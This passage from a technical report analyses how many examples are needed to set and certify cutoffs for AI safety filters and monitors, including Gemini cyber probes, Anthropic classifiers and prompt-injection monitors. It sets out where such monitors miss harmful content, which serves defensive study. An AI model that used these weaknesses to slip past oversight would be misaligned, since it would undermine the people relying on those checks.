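Counting down α × m places gives a cutoff that breaks the cap about half the time. Tong and colleagues simulated the toy case with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them benign. They chose each cutoff so that the observed false-positive rate was at most 5%, but the true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

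Their solution is to count down fewer places. Write t* for the cutoff at which the true false-positive rate is exactly α. The r-th highest benign score lies below t*, and so breaks the cap, only if fewer than r examples score above t*. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so

probability of breaking the cap = Σ (m choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1.

The operator picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ, the risk they accept. With 500 benign examples, a 5% cap and δ = 5%, they would use the 17th-highest score instead of the 25th. If scores can tie, placing the cutoff just above the chosen score means ties only make the rule more cautious. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the best r has no explicit formula, but a computer finds it easily.

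Even the highest benign score breaks the cap with probability (1 − α)^m. For a 95% guarantee this must be at most 0.05, so

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α) ≈ 3/α.

The table compares this minimum with the other two requirements.

| Cap α | Needed to tell α from 2α (lower bound) | Smallest set for a 95% guarantee | Needed to measure α to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 59 | 7,300 |
| 1% | 160 | 299 | 38,000 |
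| 0.1% | 1,600 | 2,995 | 384,000 |
| 0.05% | 3,300 | 5,990 | 768,000 |

Tong and colleagues claim the minimum only for methods that use one of the sorted scores as the cutoff. A two-point argument extends it to other methods. Suppose a method always picks a cutoff of 0.99 or lower on benign traffic A. Traffic B is the same, except that benign messages scoring above 0.99 replace slightly more than 0.1% of A's messages. An evaluation set of m examples from B contains none of the replacements with probability of about 0.999^m. It then looks exactly like a set from A, so the method picks a cutoff of 0.99 or lower and breaks the cap. Keeping this probability below 5% takes about 2,995 examples. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) proves a similar limit in experimental design for any procedure that must work for all distributions and certifies a low risk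 after seeing no losses.

Many small evaluation sets have fewer examples than this minimum. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) has 150 normal examples for setting a cutoff. With 150 examples, the tightest cap that can be supported with 95% confidence is about 2%. For a cap of 1%, even setting the cutoff at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within the cap.

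The same arithmetic applies to tests of a chatbot's own outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts. On a benchmark of 313 prompts, such a model has a 73% chance of producing no harmful output. Even finding no harmful output on 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, shows only that the rate is probably below 0.14%.

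### What the guarantee costs

With a cap of 0.1% and the minimum of 2,995 benign examples, the operator has to set the cutoff at the highest benign score, which future benign messages exceed only 0.033% of the time on average. That is about a third of the false-alarm rate the cap allows, so the filter misses more harmful messages than it would at the cap. The table gives original calculations for larger sets, and its last column is the miss rate in the toy case at the mean false-positive rate.

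| Benign examples | Score used as the cutoff | Mean false-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | highest | 0.033% | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | 5th-highest | 0.050% | 90.2% |
| 100,000 | 84th-highest | 0.084% | 87.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 948th-highest | 0.095% | 86.6% |

With unlimited data, the miss rate would be 86.2%. Most of the avoidable misses disappear by 100,000 examples, when about 100 benign messages score above the right cutoff.

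Benign examples are easier to collect in such numbers than harmful ones, because almost all traffic is benign. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, an operator could skip labelling and set a cutoff that flags 0.1% of all traffic. At most a tenth of the flagged messages would be harmful, so the false-positive rate would be between 0.09% and 0.1%. The shortcut fails when the share of traffic that is harmful is about equal to the cap. If that share were 0.1%, all the messages a good filter flagged could be harmful, and the cutoff would be higher than the cap requires.

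### Why a general-purpose bound is too loose

Some guarantees rely on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured share of benign examples above a cutoff is within

√(log(2/δ) / (2m))

of the true share, at every possible cutoff at once. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* uses it for a cutoff set on safe data alone.

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, or 14 times a cap of 0.1%. If no benign example scored above the cutoff, the operator would need about 1.5 million examples to guarantee that cap even with a one-sided version of the inequality, but only 2,995 with the exact binomial calculation.

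The DKW margin is so wide because it is the same at every cutoff, so it has to cover the middle of the score distribution, where the measured share varies most. With 10,000 examples, the measured share above a cutoff near the median has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Where the true share is 0.1%, the standard deviation is only about 0.03 points.

An operator who wants to choose among several caps after seeing the results does need a bound that holds at all cutoffs. Bates and colleagues propose bounds that are tighter in the tail than the DKW inequality. With 1,000 benign examples and the cutoff set at the highest benign score, their adjustment based on the generalised Simes inequality limits the false-positive rate to 0.46% with 90% confidence. The DKW inequality gives about 4%, and the binomial calculation for this one cutoff gives 0.23%.

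### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is another way to turn benign scores into a cutoff. It works as follows:

1. Finish training the filter, then score m new benign examples with it.
2. For each incoming message, count the benign examples that score at least as high, add one, and divide by m + 1. The result is the message's conformal p-value.
3. Flag the message if its p-value is at most α.

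The method assumes that the benign examples and the incoming benign message are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same traffic satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the incoming message is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, so the probability that its p-value is at most α is no more than α.

With m benign examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a cap of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them. With fewer, the filter flags nothing. *CRC-Screen* (2026) derives the same lower bound for a screen that caps missed hazards in orders for synthetic DNA. That screen uses about 55 hazardous examples to set each cutoff, so it can't support a cap on misses below about 1.8%.

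Conformal calibration needs only 999 examples when the binomial rule needs 2,995 because the two guarantees differ. The conformal guarantee applies to the average false-positive rate over all the evaluation sets the operator might have drawn. With m = 100 and α = 1%, the filter flags messages that score above all 100 benign examples. Its false-positive rate averages 0.99%, which is within the cap. But the rate is above 1% whenever all 100 examples score below t*, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or 37%. In one set out of twenty, the rate is about 3% or more.

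A larger evaluation set makes overshoots smaller but not rarer. With 10,000 examples and a cap of 0.1%, the false-alarm rate exceeds the cap in about 46% of draws. It is below 0.157% in 95% of them, according to *FARE*. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the conformal guarantee as controlling only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the distribution's tail determines how often an operator gets an unfavourable sample.

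An average guarantee can be enough for an operator who draws a new evaluation set every day, since high and low false-alarm rates average out over time. As Bates and colleagues note, it is less useful to a company that buys one expensive dataset and relies on it for months. Every benign user of that company's filter faces the same cutoff, and the company doesn't know whether that cutoff keeps the false-alarm rate within the cap.

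Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces the stronger guarantee to work on tolerance limits in the 1940s. Conformal calibration and the binomial rule both use one of the sorted scores as the cutoff and differ only in which one. With 10,000 benign examples and a cap of 0.1%, conformal calibration uses the tenth-highest score, and the binomial rule uses the fifth-highest.

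Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a monitor that can use either guarantee. It checks a language model's output as the model writes and raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses the cutoff. In tests on harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within the chosen limits. In a test on mathematical reasoning, the version with the average guarantee caught more wrong answers, as expected from its less cautious cutoff. The authors recommend the stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough examples to support it.

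### ConformalGuard: a test on email filters

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured what conformal calibration changes in practice. They used 39,935 public emails, some legitimate and the rest phishing or spam, and three models that score how suspicious an email is. They trained one of these, the small language model BERT, for the task. They asked the other two, the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability of phishing.

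For a cap of 1%, they compared conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails with an ordinary cutoff tuned on a separate validation set containing 1,705 legitimate emails. They then tested both on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones.

| Model | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, ordinary → conformal | Miss rate, ordinary → conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 0.4% → 0.5% |
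| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 6.2% → 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 11.3% → 43.6% |

Conformal calibration kept all three models under the cap, but it doubled Claude's miss rate and nearly quadrupled GPT-4o's. For BERT the difference was small, though it would still matter to the people who review flagged emails. In a simulated inbox where 2% of emails were phishing, false alarms fell from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

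Chance alone can't explain the 4.0% false-positive rate of Claude's ordinary cutoff. A cutoff that flags 4% of legitimate emails would flag about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, while the cap allows 17. The excess probably comes from how tied scores were handled, or from a difference between the validation and test emails, rather than from having too few examples. Claude's result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary cutoffs generally exceed the cap by this much.

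The coarse scores explain most of the other results. Bista and colleagues also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways to turn scores into better probabilities. Neither method reorders the emails, and with only 10 or 11 distinct scores, the cutoff stayed between the same two values, so the error rates for Claude and GPT-4o were identical to those of the ordinary cutoff.

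Conformal calibration can't split a group of emails with the same score either. GPT-4o has no available cutoff with a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so under a cap of 1% the filter has to use the one at 0.1%, which leaves most of the allowance unused. The same cutoff applies for every cap tested from 0.1% to 1%.

Finer scores lowered the miss rate. Bista and colleagues made GPT-4o's answers slightly random and averaged three of them, which raised the number of distinct scores to 105. The miss rate under conformal calibration fell to 26.8%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random gave a miss rate of 20%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email might get through one day and not the next.

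### How the size and source of the calibration set mattered

To see how many legitimate emails the method needs, Bista and colleagues drew random subsets of their 2,000 and recalibrated BERT on each.

| Legitimate emails used | False-positive rate (mean ± standard deviation) | Miss rate (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 0.5% |

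The last row shows zero because the pool holds only 2,000 emails, so every repetition used all of them. By the Beta distribution, the false-positive rate would still vary across fresh sets of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points under a cap of 1%. Subsets of 1,000 also overlap heavily, and fresh sets of that size would give a standard deviation of about 0.3 points rather than 0.2.

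Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, which is enough for the average guarantee at a cap of 1%. But with fresh sets of 2,000 emails and finely graded scores, the false-alarm rate would still exceed the cap in about 47% of draws. To stay within the cap with 95% confidence, an operator could use the same 2,000 emails and set the cutoff at the 13th-highest score instead of the 20th.

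They also calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on those from another. BERT, calibrated on emails from the energy company Enron, flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails in the SpamAssassin collection, twice the cap. GPT-4o, calibrated on SpamAssassin, flagged 1.7% of the legitimate Enron emails. Claude stayed under the cap whichever source it was calibrated on. Neither the average guarantee nor the stronger one covers a change of source, because the calibration examples are then no longer exchangeable with the traffic.

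### Counting independent examples

The formulas for m also assume that benign examples are independent, but messages from the same conversation or task usually resemble one another. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this problem for monitors that read a language model's internal activations while it works as an agent.

If a monitor checks ten messages in each benign task, and each message independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, about 40% of these tasks will have at least one. An operator who cares about interrupted tasks should therefore take the highest score from each task and count tasks, not messages, towards m.

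When only independent groups are counted, evaluation sets can be much smaller than they look. One of Gao's experiments produced 2,237 scored steps in the test alone, but its calibration set had only 23 independent benign groups of tasks. Guaranteeing a cap on false alarms with 95% confidence takes 29 groups for a 10% cap and 59 for a 5% cap, so the monitor set no cutoff and raised no alarms. Gao doesn't count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

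### A cap says nothing about the miss rate

A filter that gives every message a random score can meet any cap on false alarms. With a cap of 0.1%, it would flag 0.1% of benign messages and miss 99.9% of harmful ones.

Filters that rank messages well can also fail at a tight cap. In another of Gao's experiments, monitors predicted whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One monitor scored a random harmful attempt higher than a random benign one 92% of the time. At the cutoff for a 5% cap, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions.

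Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, derive minimax bounds on the excess miss rate, which is how far a chosen rule's miss rate exceeds that of the best rule within the cap. They first assume that the operator knows the benign distribution exactly and has n harmful examples. If the rules are cutoffs on a single score, the lowest cutoff that meets the cap flags everything that the other permitted cutoffs flag. It is therefore the best choice whatever the harmful messages look like, and the excess is zero even without harmful examples. If many benign messages share one score, there may be no lowest permitted cutoff, in which case the excess is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors.

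The problem is harder when the operator chooses between rules that flag different messages, such as two filters, each with its cutoff set at the cap. The operator then has to compare their miss rates on harmful examples, and the excess is of order n^(-1/2).

When the operator must also learn the benign distribution from examples, Kalan and Kpotufe let the chosen rule exceed the cap by a small margin. Without some margin, no useful bound on the excess miss rate can hold for all distributions. For example, if nearly all harmful messages score just above t*, a cutoff at t* would catch them. But an operator who wants to respect the cap in 95% of draws has to set the cutoff slightly higher in most draws, and then misses nearly all the harmful messages. Real score curves are usually smoother, and in the toy case the same caution with 10,000 benign examples adds only about four percentage points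 to the miss rate.

The operator can measure the miss rate separately, on harmful examples. The cutoff was chosen without them, so the operator can use them all without the bias that comes from tuning a cutoff on both kinds of example.

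## What deployed filters use, and what their evaluation sets can support

Whether the statistical limits on cutoffs matter for deployed filters depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Developers estimate their cutoffs from labelled examples.
2. They have too few examples for the precision they want.
3. An imprecise cutoff has consequences worth caring about.

If one of these premises is false for a particular filter, a larger evaluation set would barely improve that filter. Companies publish few details about their cutoffs, but enough to test the premises on a handful of filters.

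### Cutoffs that don't come from data

0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic* is a guide to SusFactor, a commercial filter that scores prompts for signs of an attack on a chatbot. At the default cutoff of 0.5, the filter catches 88% of attacks and flags 9% of benign prompts. Some customers keep this default instead of estimating a cutoff. Their cutoff has no sampling error, but 0DIN warns that it is almost certainly not the best choice for their application.

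Other filters return a label without a score. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which read a written policy, and reports F1 scores of about 83% on one public test set and 80% on another. An operator who wants such a filter to flag more has to change its prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts for a similar filter, and no alternative beat the original on both misses and false alarms. Choosing among nine prompts is much like choosing among nine cutoffs, so the cube-root limit doesn't apply.

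Policy can also determine where the boundary lies. In a post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its classifiers block anyway to miss fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It can use an evaluation set to measure how many benign requests a given margin blocks, but it has to decide for itself how many are acceptable.

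### How Google DeepMind chose a cutoff for Gemini

The filters that Kramár and colleagues built for Google's Gemini models are the best-documented case of a cutoff estimated from data. They are probes, small classifiers that use the internal activations of the language model they protect to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

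The team chose the cutoff that minimized a weighted average of error rates on its validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the weights of 50 and 5 mean that one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

The paper marks only two of its nine data sets as used for validation, one of short benign prompts (8,283 validation examples) and one of short attacks (483). It also lists validation counts for some of the sets it marks as unused for validation, including one of only 80 conversations. If those sets influenced the cutoff, the smallest probably added much of the noise.

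Neither validation set contains benign cybersecurity questions, so their weight of 2 had no effect on the cutoff. The probe the team selected flags 0.7% of ordinary test prompts but 6.7% of short benign questions about cybersecurity.

A probe's score is continuous and the team minimised a weighted error, so the cube-root limit applies if the score curves cross at a nonzero angle.

### The noise from two separate sets

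The running example used a random sample of traffic, but the Gemini team had a set of m1 attacks and a separate set of m0 benign prompts. The following derivation is original.

Compare the best cutoff with one a short distance d above it. The measured costs differ only because of the prompts that score between the two. A share f1·d of all attacks scores there, and the share in the sample has a variance of about f1·d/m1. Since a miss has weight w1, the attacks contribute w1²·f1·d/m1 to the variance of the measured difference in cost. The benign prompts contribute w0²·f0·d/m0. At the best cutoff w1·f1 = w0·f0, so the total is

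variance = w1·f1 × d × (w1/m1 + w0/m0).

As before, the true difference in cost grows as d², and noise can hide it up to a distance proportional to

(w1/m1 + w0/m0)^(1/3).

For the Gemini probe, w1/m1 is 5/483 (0.0104) and w0/m0 is 50/8,283 (0.0060). The attacks therefore account for about 63% of the noise, even though a miss has a tenth of the weight of a false alarm.

Halving the error in the cutoff takes eight times as many examples of both kinds, or about 3,900 attacks and 66,000 benign prompts. Adding only attacks would reduce the error by at most 28%, however many were added. Attacks are still better to add first, because another 483 would reduce the error by 12%, while another 8,283 benign prompts would reduce it by 7%.

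For a fixed number of labels, the noise is lowest when m1/m0 equals √(w1/w0). With the same 8,766 labels, the best split is about 2,100 attacks and 6,700 benign prompts, which would lower the error by roughly 15%.

Le Cam's two-point method gives a lower bound that depends on the same sum. As in the running example, the unavoidable error, which occurs with probability at least 1/4, is a little over a third of the standard deviation from counting errors.

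### What this means for the probe's error rates

To convert noise in the cutoff into error rates, we need the shape of the score curves, which the paper doesn't give. Two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 3.82 apart are a reasonable stand-in, because a single cutoff on them reproduces the selected probe's reported results on short test prompts, with 8.6% of attacks missed and 0.7% of benign prompts flagged. The table gives our own calculations, which use these curves, the paper's weights, and sets of 483 attacks and 8,283 benign prompts.

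| Quantity | At the best cutoff | Standard deviation between samples | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 9.5% | 1.5 points | 6.9% to 12.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0.60% | 0.15 points | 0.36% to 0.96% |

On a service with a million benign prompts a day, the range for false positives corresponds to between 3,600 and 9,600 false alarms a day. Reducing the standard deviation of the miss rate to half a percentage point would take 27 times as much data, or about 13,000 attacks and 224,000 benign prompts. Methods that smooth the score curves would need fewer examples if the curves are in fact smooth.

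The existing evaluation sets are large enough to choose a cutoff with close to the minimum weighted loss. The loss curve is nearly flat around the best cutoff, so the mean excess loss is about 1.7% of the minimum.

### Choosing the weights

Kramár and colleagues first weighted missed attacks at 1, then raised the weight to 5 because the miss rates seemed extremely high. For the selected type of probe, the miss rate on short attacks fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, while the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%. The miss rate on attacks that another model had disguised as stories fell from 70% to 42%.

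In the bell-curve model, this change of weights moves the best cutoff by 0.42, nearly five times the sampling standard deviation of 0.09. The model predicts a miss rate of 18.7% before the change and 9.5% after it, close to the reported figures. This suggests that most of the difference comes from the cutoff. But the team also uses weighted validation loss to pick the probe from 100 training runs with different random seeds, so the new weights may have selected a different probe too.

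The choice of weight therefore mattered far more than sampling error. The developers also revised the weight after looking at the error rates, so they evidently cared about the miss rate itself. With 483 attacks in the validation set, that rate is uncertain by about plus or minus three percentage points.

Kramár and colleagues also tried fixed limits on false-positive rates when comparing probes but found the results confusing because the measure jumped when a probe crossed a limit.

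### What the published error bars leave out

The error bars for the Gemini probes show how much the test loss would vary if the team trained another 100 probes and picked the best one using the same validation prompts. The team used a smoothed bootstrap because an ordinary one tends to pick the same probe repeatedly. The error bars don't cover the sampling error in the cutoff, and a different set of validation prompts would add further variation.

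The validation set ranks the training runs unreliably. Picking the run with the lowest validation loss usually lowered test loss slightly, but raised it for one type of probe. The chosen run often did much worse on the test data than the best run. Random noise may partly explain this, as may the choice of prompts, since the benign test prompts are all coding requests and the benign validation prompts include none.

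The same problem affects comparisons between types of probe. In resampled comparisons, the selected type beat one designed by automated search 51% of the time. Kramár and colleagues conclude that identifying the best type would take more training runs or a larger evaluation set.

### Anthropic's target of 0.1%

Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of WildChat's roughly one million conversations they used to set their cutoffs at a 0.1% refusal rate. The table shows how precise the cutoff would be for different sample sizes, assuming the conversations are independent and benign. The range for 10,000 conversations comes from *FARE*, and the other figures were calculated for this report.

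| Conversations used | Expected number above the cutoff | 95% range for the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.048% to 0.171% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.081% to 0.121% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

The paper compares four systems. The oldest checks prompts and answers separately. The second uses a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. The third is the two-stage cascade, and the fourth uses a probe as the cascade's first stage.

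| System | Stated target | Refusal rate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% on WildChat for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Final system | Not stated | 0.050% |

The figure for the final system comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on it. The team also used the 0.1% target in experiments comparing probes with other classifiers, but the paper doesn't explain how the team set the final system's cutoffs.

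All three systems with a stated target refused less than 0.1% of production traffic. The cascade's low rate is unsurprising because both stages must flag an exchange before the system refuses it. An unlucky sample could explain the exchange classifier's low rate only if the sample was small. If the team used 2,000 conversations, the chance of setting a cutoff with a true refusal rate of 0.038% or lower is about 18%. With 10,000 conversations, the chance is about 0.6%, so a difference between WildChat and production traffic is the more likely explanation.

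Measuring the refusal rate on live traffic requires no labels, so it can be very precise. We calculate that distinguishing a refusal rate of 0.038% from one of 0.036% takes about seven million exchanges per system. A busy service can supply that many, which is more than any team of reviewers could label.

Misses are much harder to count. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the oldest system and one in 198,000 against the final system. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. These figures are only weak evidence that the final system, at its chosen cutoffs, misses fewer attacks.

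The team also tested its classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. Its best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through. If all 7,000 exchanges were independent, the standard deviation of that estimate would be about 0.14 percentage points. The true value is probably larger, because one attacker often tries many versions of the same idea.

### Advice to operators

0DIN advises customers to label prompts from their own traffic. It recommends at least 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, preferably 300 of each, and 1,000 of each to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 5%. By this report's own calculation, just under 400 benign prompts are enough to keep the probability of mistaking either rate for the other at 5%.

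For tight caps, the same numbers are too small. Even 1,000 benign prompts can guarantee a cap of only about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

0DIN also provides code that computes a bootstrap interval for both error rates at a chosen cutoff. This works well if enough benign prompts score above the cutoff. But SusFactor gives most prompts a score close to 0 or 1, and 0DIN notes that a very low false-positive rate requires a cutoff near 0.99. If none of 1,000 benign prompts scores that high, none will in any resample, and the code will report an interval of 0% to 0% for the false-positive rate, even though the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

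0DIN also offers the weighted-cost rule, applied to the numbers of misses and false alarms. These counts have to reflect real traffic. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of prompts are attacks, the false-positive rate should have about five times the weight of the miss rate. A customer who applied the formula to the raw counts from 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts would instead give the miss rate 20 times the weight of the false-positive rate, and would set the cutoff far too low.

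Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, recommends much larger sets for cutoffs that cap the false-positive rate. Berlin's rule requires 16,000 benign examples to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within ±50% of its value, 64,000 for ±25% and 400,000 for ±10%. Cisco, the networking company where Berlin works, estimates that attacks are usually less than 0.1% of traffic. At that prevalence, most flags are wrong even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

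Berlin tested a method for setting such cutoffs on credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to fit it and another 139,315 to check it. With a target of 0.1%, the method flagged 0.1005% of the legitimate transactions in the check set. With a target of 0.01%, it flagged 13 of them, or 0.0093%, with a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016%.

These results are closer to the targets than expected for samples of this size. Only about 60 of the transactions used for fitting score above the right cutoff for the 0.1% target, and only about six score above the one for the 0.01% target. Given noise in both sets, the typical relative error would be about 15% for the first target and 50% for the second, but the observed errors were about 0.5% and 7%.

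Because retraining a filter changes its scores, Berlin's method converts each version's scores to a common scale on which a cutoff of 0.5 always gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Developers can rescore the same benign examples with each new version, so a large benign set remains useful as long as the traffic doesn't change much.

### Public test sets

Operators without their own data may turn to public test sets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combines four of them to compare 14 filters: HarmBench (400 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), BeaverTails (27,186) and RealToxicityPrompts (99,442). Removing categories outside the paper's definition of safety left 43,393 harmful examples and 35,938 safe ones.

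HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain only harmful requests, so they can't be used to estimate false alarms or set a cutoff under either rule. They also give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If a filter misses 10% of such requests, a test on 400 of them estimates that rate with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

Harsh and colleagues kept 103 of the HarmBench prompts. Of the five filters that caught the most harmful examples overall, two caught all 103 and the other three missed one each. Catching all 103 shows only that a filter's miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 2.9%.

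There are enough safe examples to set a cutoff for a 0.1% cap with a relative standard deviation of about 17%. But they all come from RealToxicityPrompts, and many seem to be borderline cases. Qwen Guard caught 84% of the harmful examples, the largest share of any filter tested, but it also flagged 46% of the safe ones, a figure calculated here from its reported precision and recall. No operator would accept that rate on ordinary chatbot traffic, so a cutoff that flagged 0.1% of these examples would probably be much too high for a real service.

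### What companies reported in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. The announcement gives neither the cutoff nor the number of test examples. The reduction is much larger than sampling noise in a carefully set cutoff would produce, and it came mainly from a better classifier.

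When the classifier flags a request, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing it. A false alarm therefore does less harm, which justifies a lower cutoff.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The cybersecurity safeguards for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they can also hinder benign users, and calls the safeguards a cautious starting point that it will adjust after seeing real use.

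The same document gives evidence that a large company can assemble far more examples than the Gemini team used. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results automatically. It found a statistically significant increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. By this report's own calculation, finding a significant difference that small takes at least about 80,000 answers from each model. Automatic labels are less reliable than expert reviewers' labels, and OpenAI warns that they may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

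Harmful examples remain scarce even at this scale. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules on harassment. The Gemini validation set contains 483 attacks, and collecting that many rule-breaking answers by random sampling would take about 5.6 million answers.

Companies sometimes report a single accuracy figure instead of separate error rates. Anthropic and US nuclear laboratories built a classifier that distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from benign ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. If both error rates were 4%, the filter would flag 40,000 of every million benign conversations. The actual false-positive rate may be far lower, but it can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

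### When an imprecise cutoff matters

Sampling error in the Gemini probe's cutoff leaves its miss rate on short attacks uncertain, between about 7% and 13%. At the same cutoff, the selected probe misses 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those disguised as stories. A more precise cutoff would do little to reduce either rate.

A filter that raises too many false alarms is also easier to correct than one that misses too many attacks, because the operator can count flags on live traffic but can't count the attacks that get through.

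Precision matters more when researchers compare filters at the same nominal false-positive rate. Two teams that each set a cutoff using 10,000 benign examples and a cap of 0.1% could easily end up with actual rates of 0.05% and 0.17%. In the bell-curve model of the Gemini probe, the miss rate would be about 30% at the first rate and 19% at the second, so the same filter could look much better to one team than to the other. Cunningham and colleagues can avoid much of this noise by using the same conversations for every classifier, but this isn't possible when comparing results between companies.

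The table shows what the published evaluation sets can support. The precision figures are this report's own calculations unless the text above attributes them to a source, and those for the Gemini probe assume the two bell curves.

| Filter or test set | Rule for the cutoff | Data | Precision supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe | Lowest weighted cost, weights 50 and 5 | 483 attacks, 8,283 benign prompts | Miss rate 6.9% to 12.8%, false-positive rate 0.36% to 0.96%, mean excess cost under 2% |
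| Anthropic's exchange classifier | 0.1% of WildChat refused | Number of conversations not reported | 0.048% to 0.171% if 10,000, 0.094% to 0.106% if a million |
| Anthropic's final system | Not stated | A month of production traffic, amount not reported | Refusal rate of 0.050%, margin unknown |
| SusFactor, default | Fixed at 0.5 | None from the customer | No sampling error in the cutoff, but error rates on the customer's traffic unknown |
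| SusFactor, tuned | Customer's choice | 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts | Tightest cap with 95% confidence about 0.3% |
| Berlin's fraud detector | Chosen false-positive rate | 59,706 legitimate transactions | About ±26% at a rate of 0.1% |
| HarmBench | None, tests misses only | 400 harmful prompts | About ±3 points at a miss rate of 10% |
| Fable 5 biology classifier | Broad boundary with a safety margin | Not reported | Can't be calculated |

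## Errors that a larger evaluation set does not remove

The calculations so far assume correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from the traffic the filter will screen. Real evaluation sets break these assumptions in several ways, and each adds an error. Most of these errors stay the same size however many examples the operator collects. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

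### A change in benign traffic

Suppose an operator caps the false-positive rate at α on one distribution of benign messages, and the filter then meets another. If the total variation distance between the two is ε, no event's probability differs by more than ε, so the false-positive rate on the new traffic can be as high as

α + ε.

The sample size doesn't appear in this formula. With a cap of 0.1%, an ε of 0.001 can double the false-positive rate. This would happen if a new group of users sent one in every thousand benign messages and the filter flagged all of theirs.

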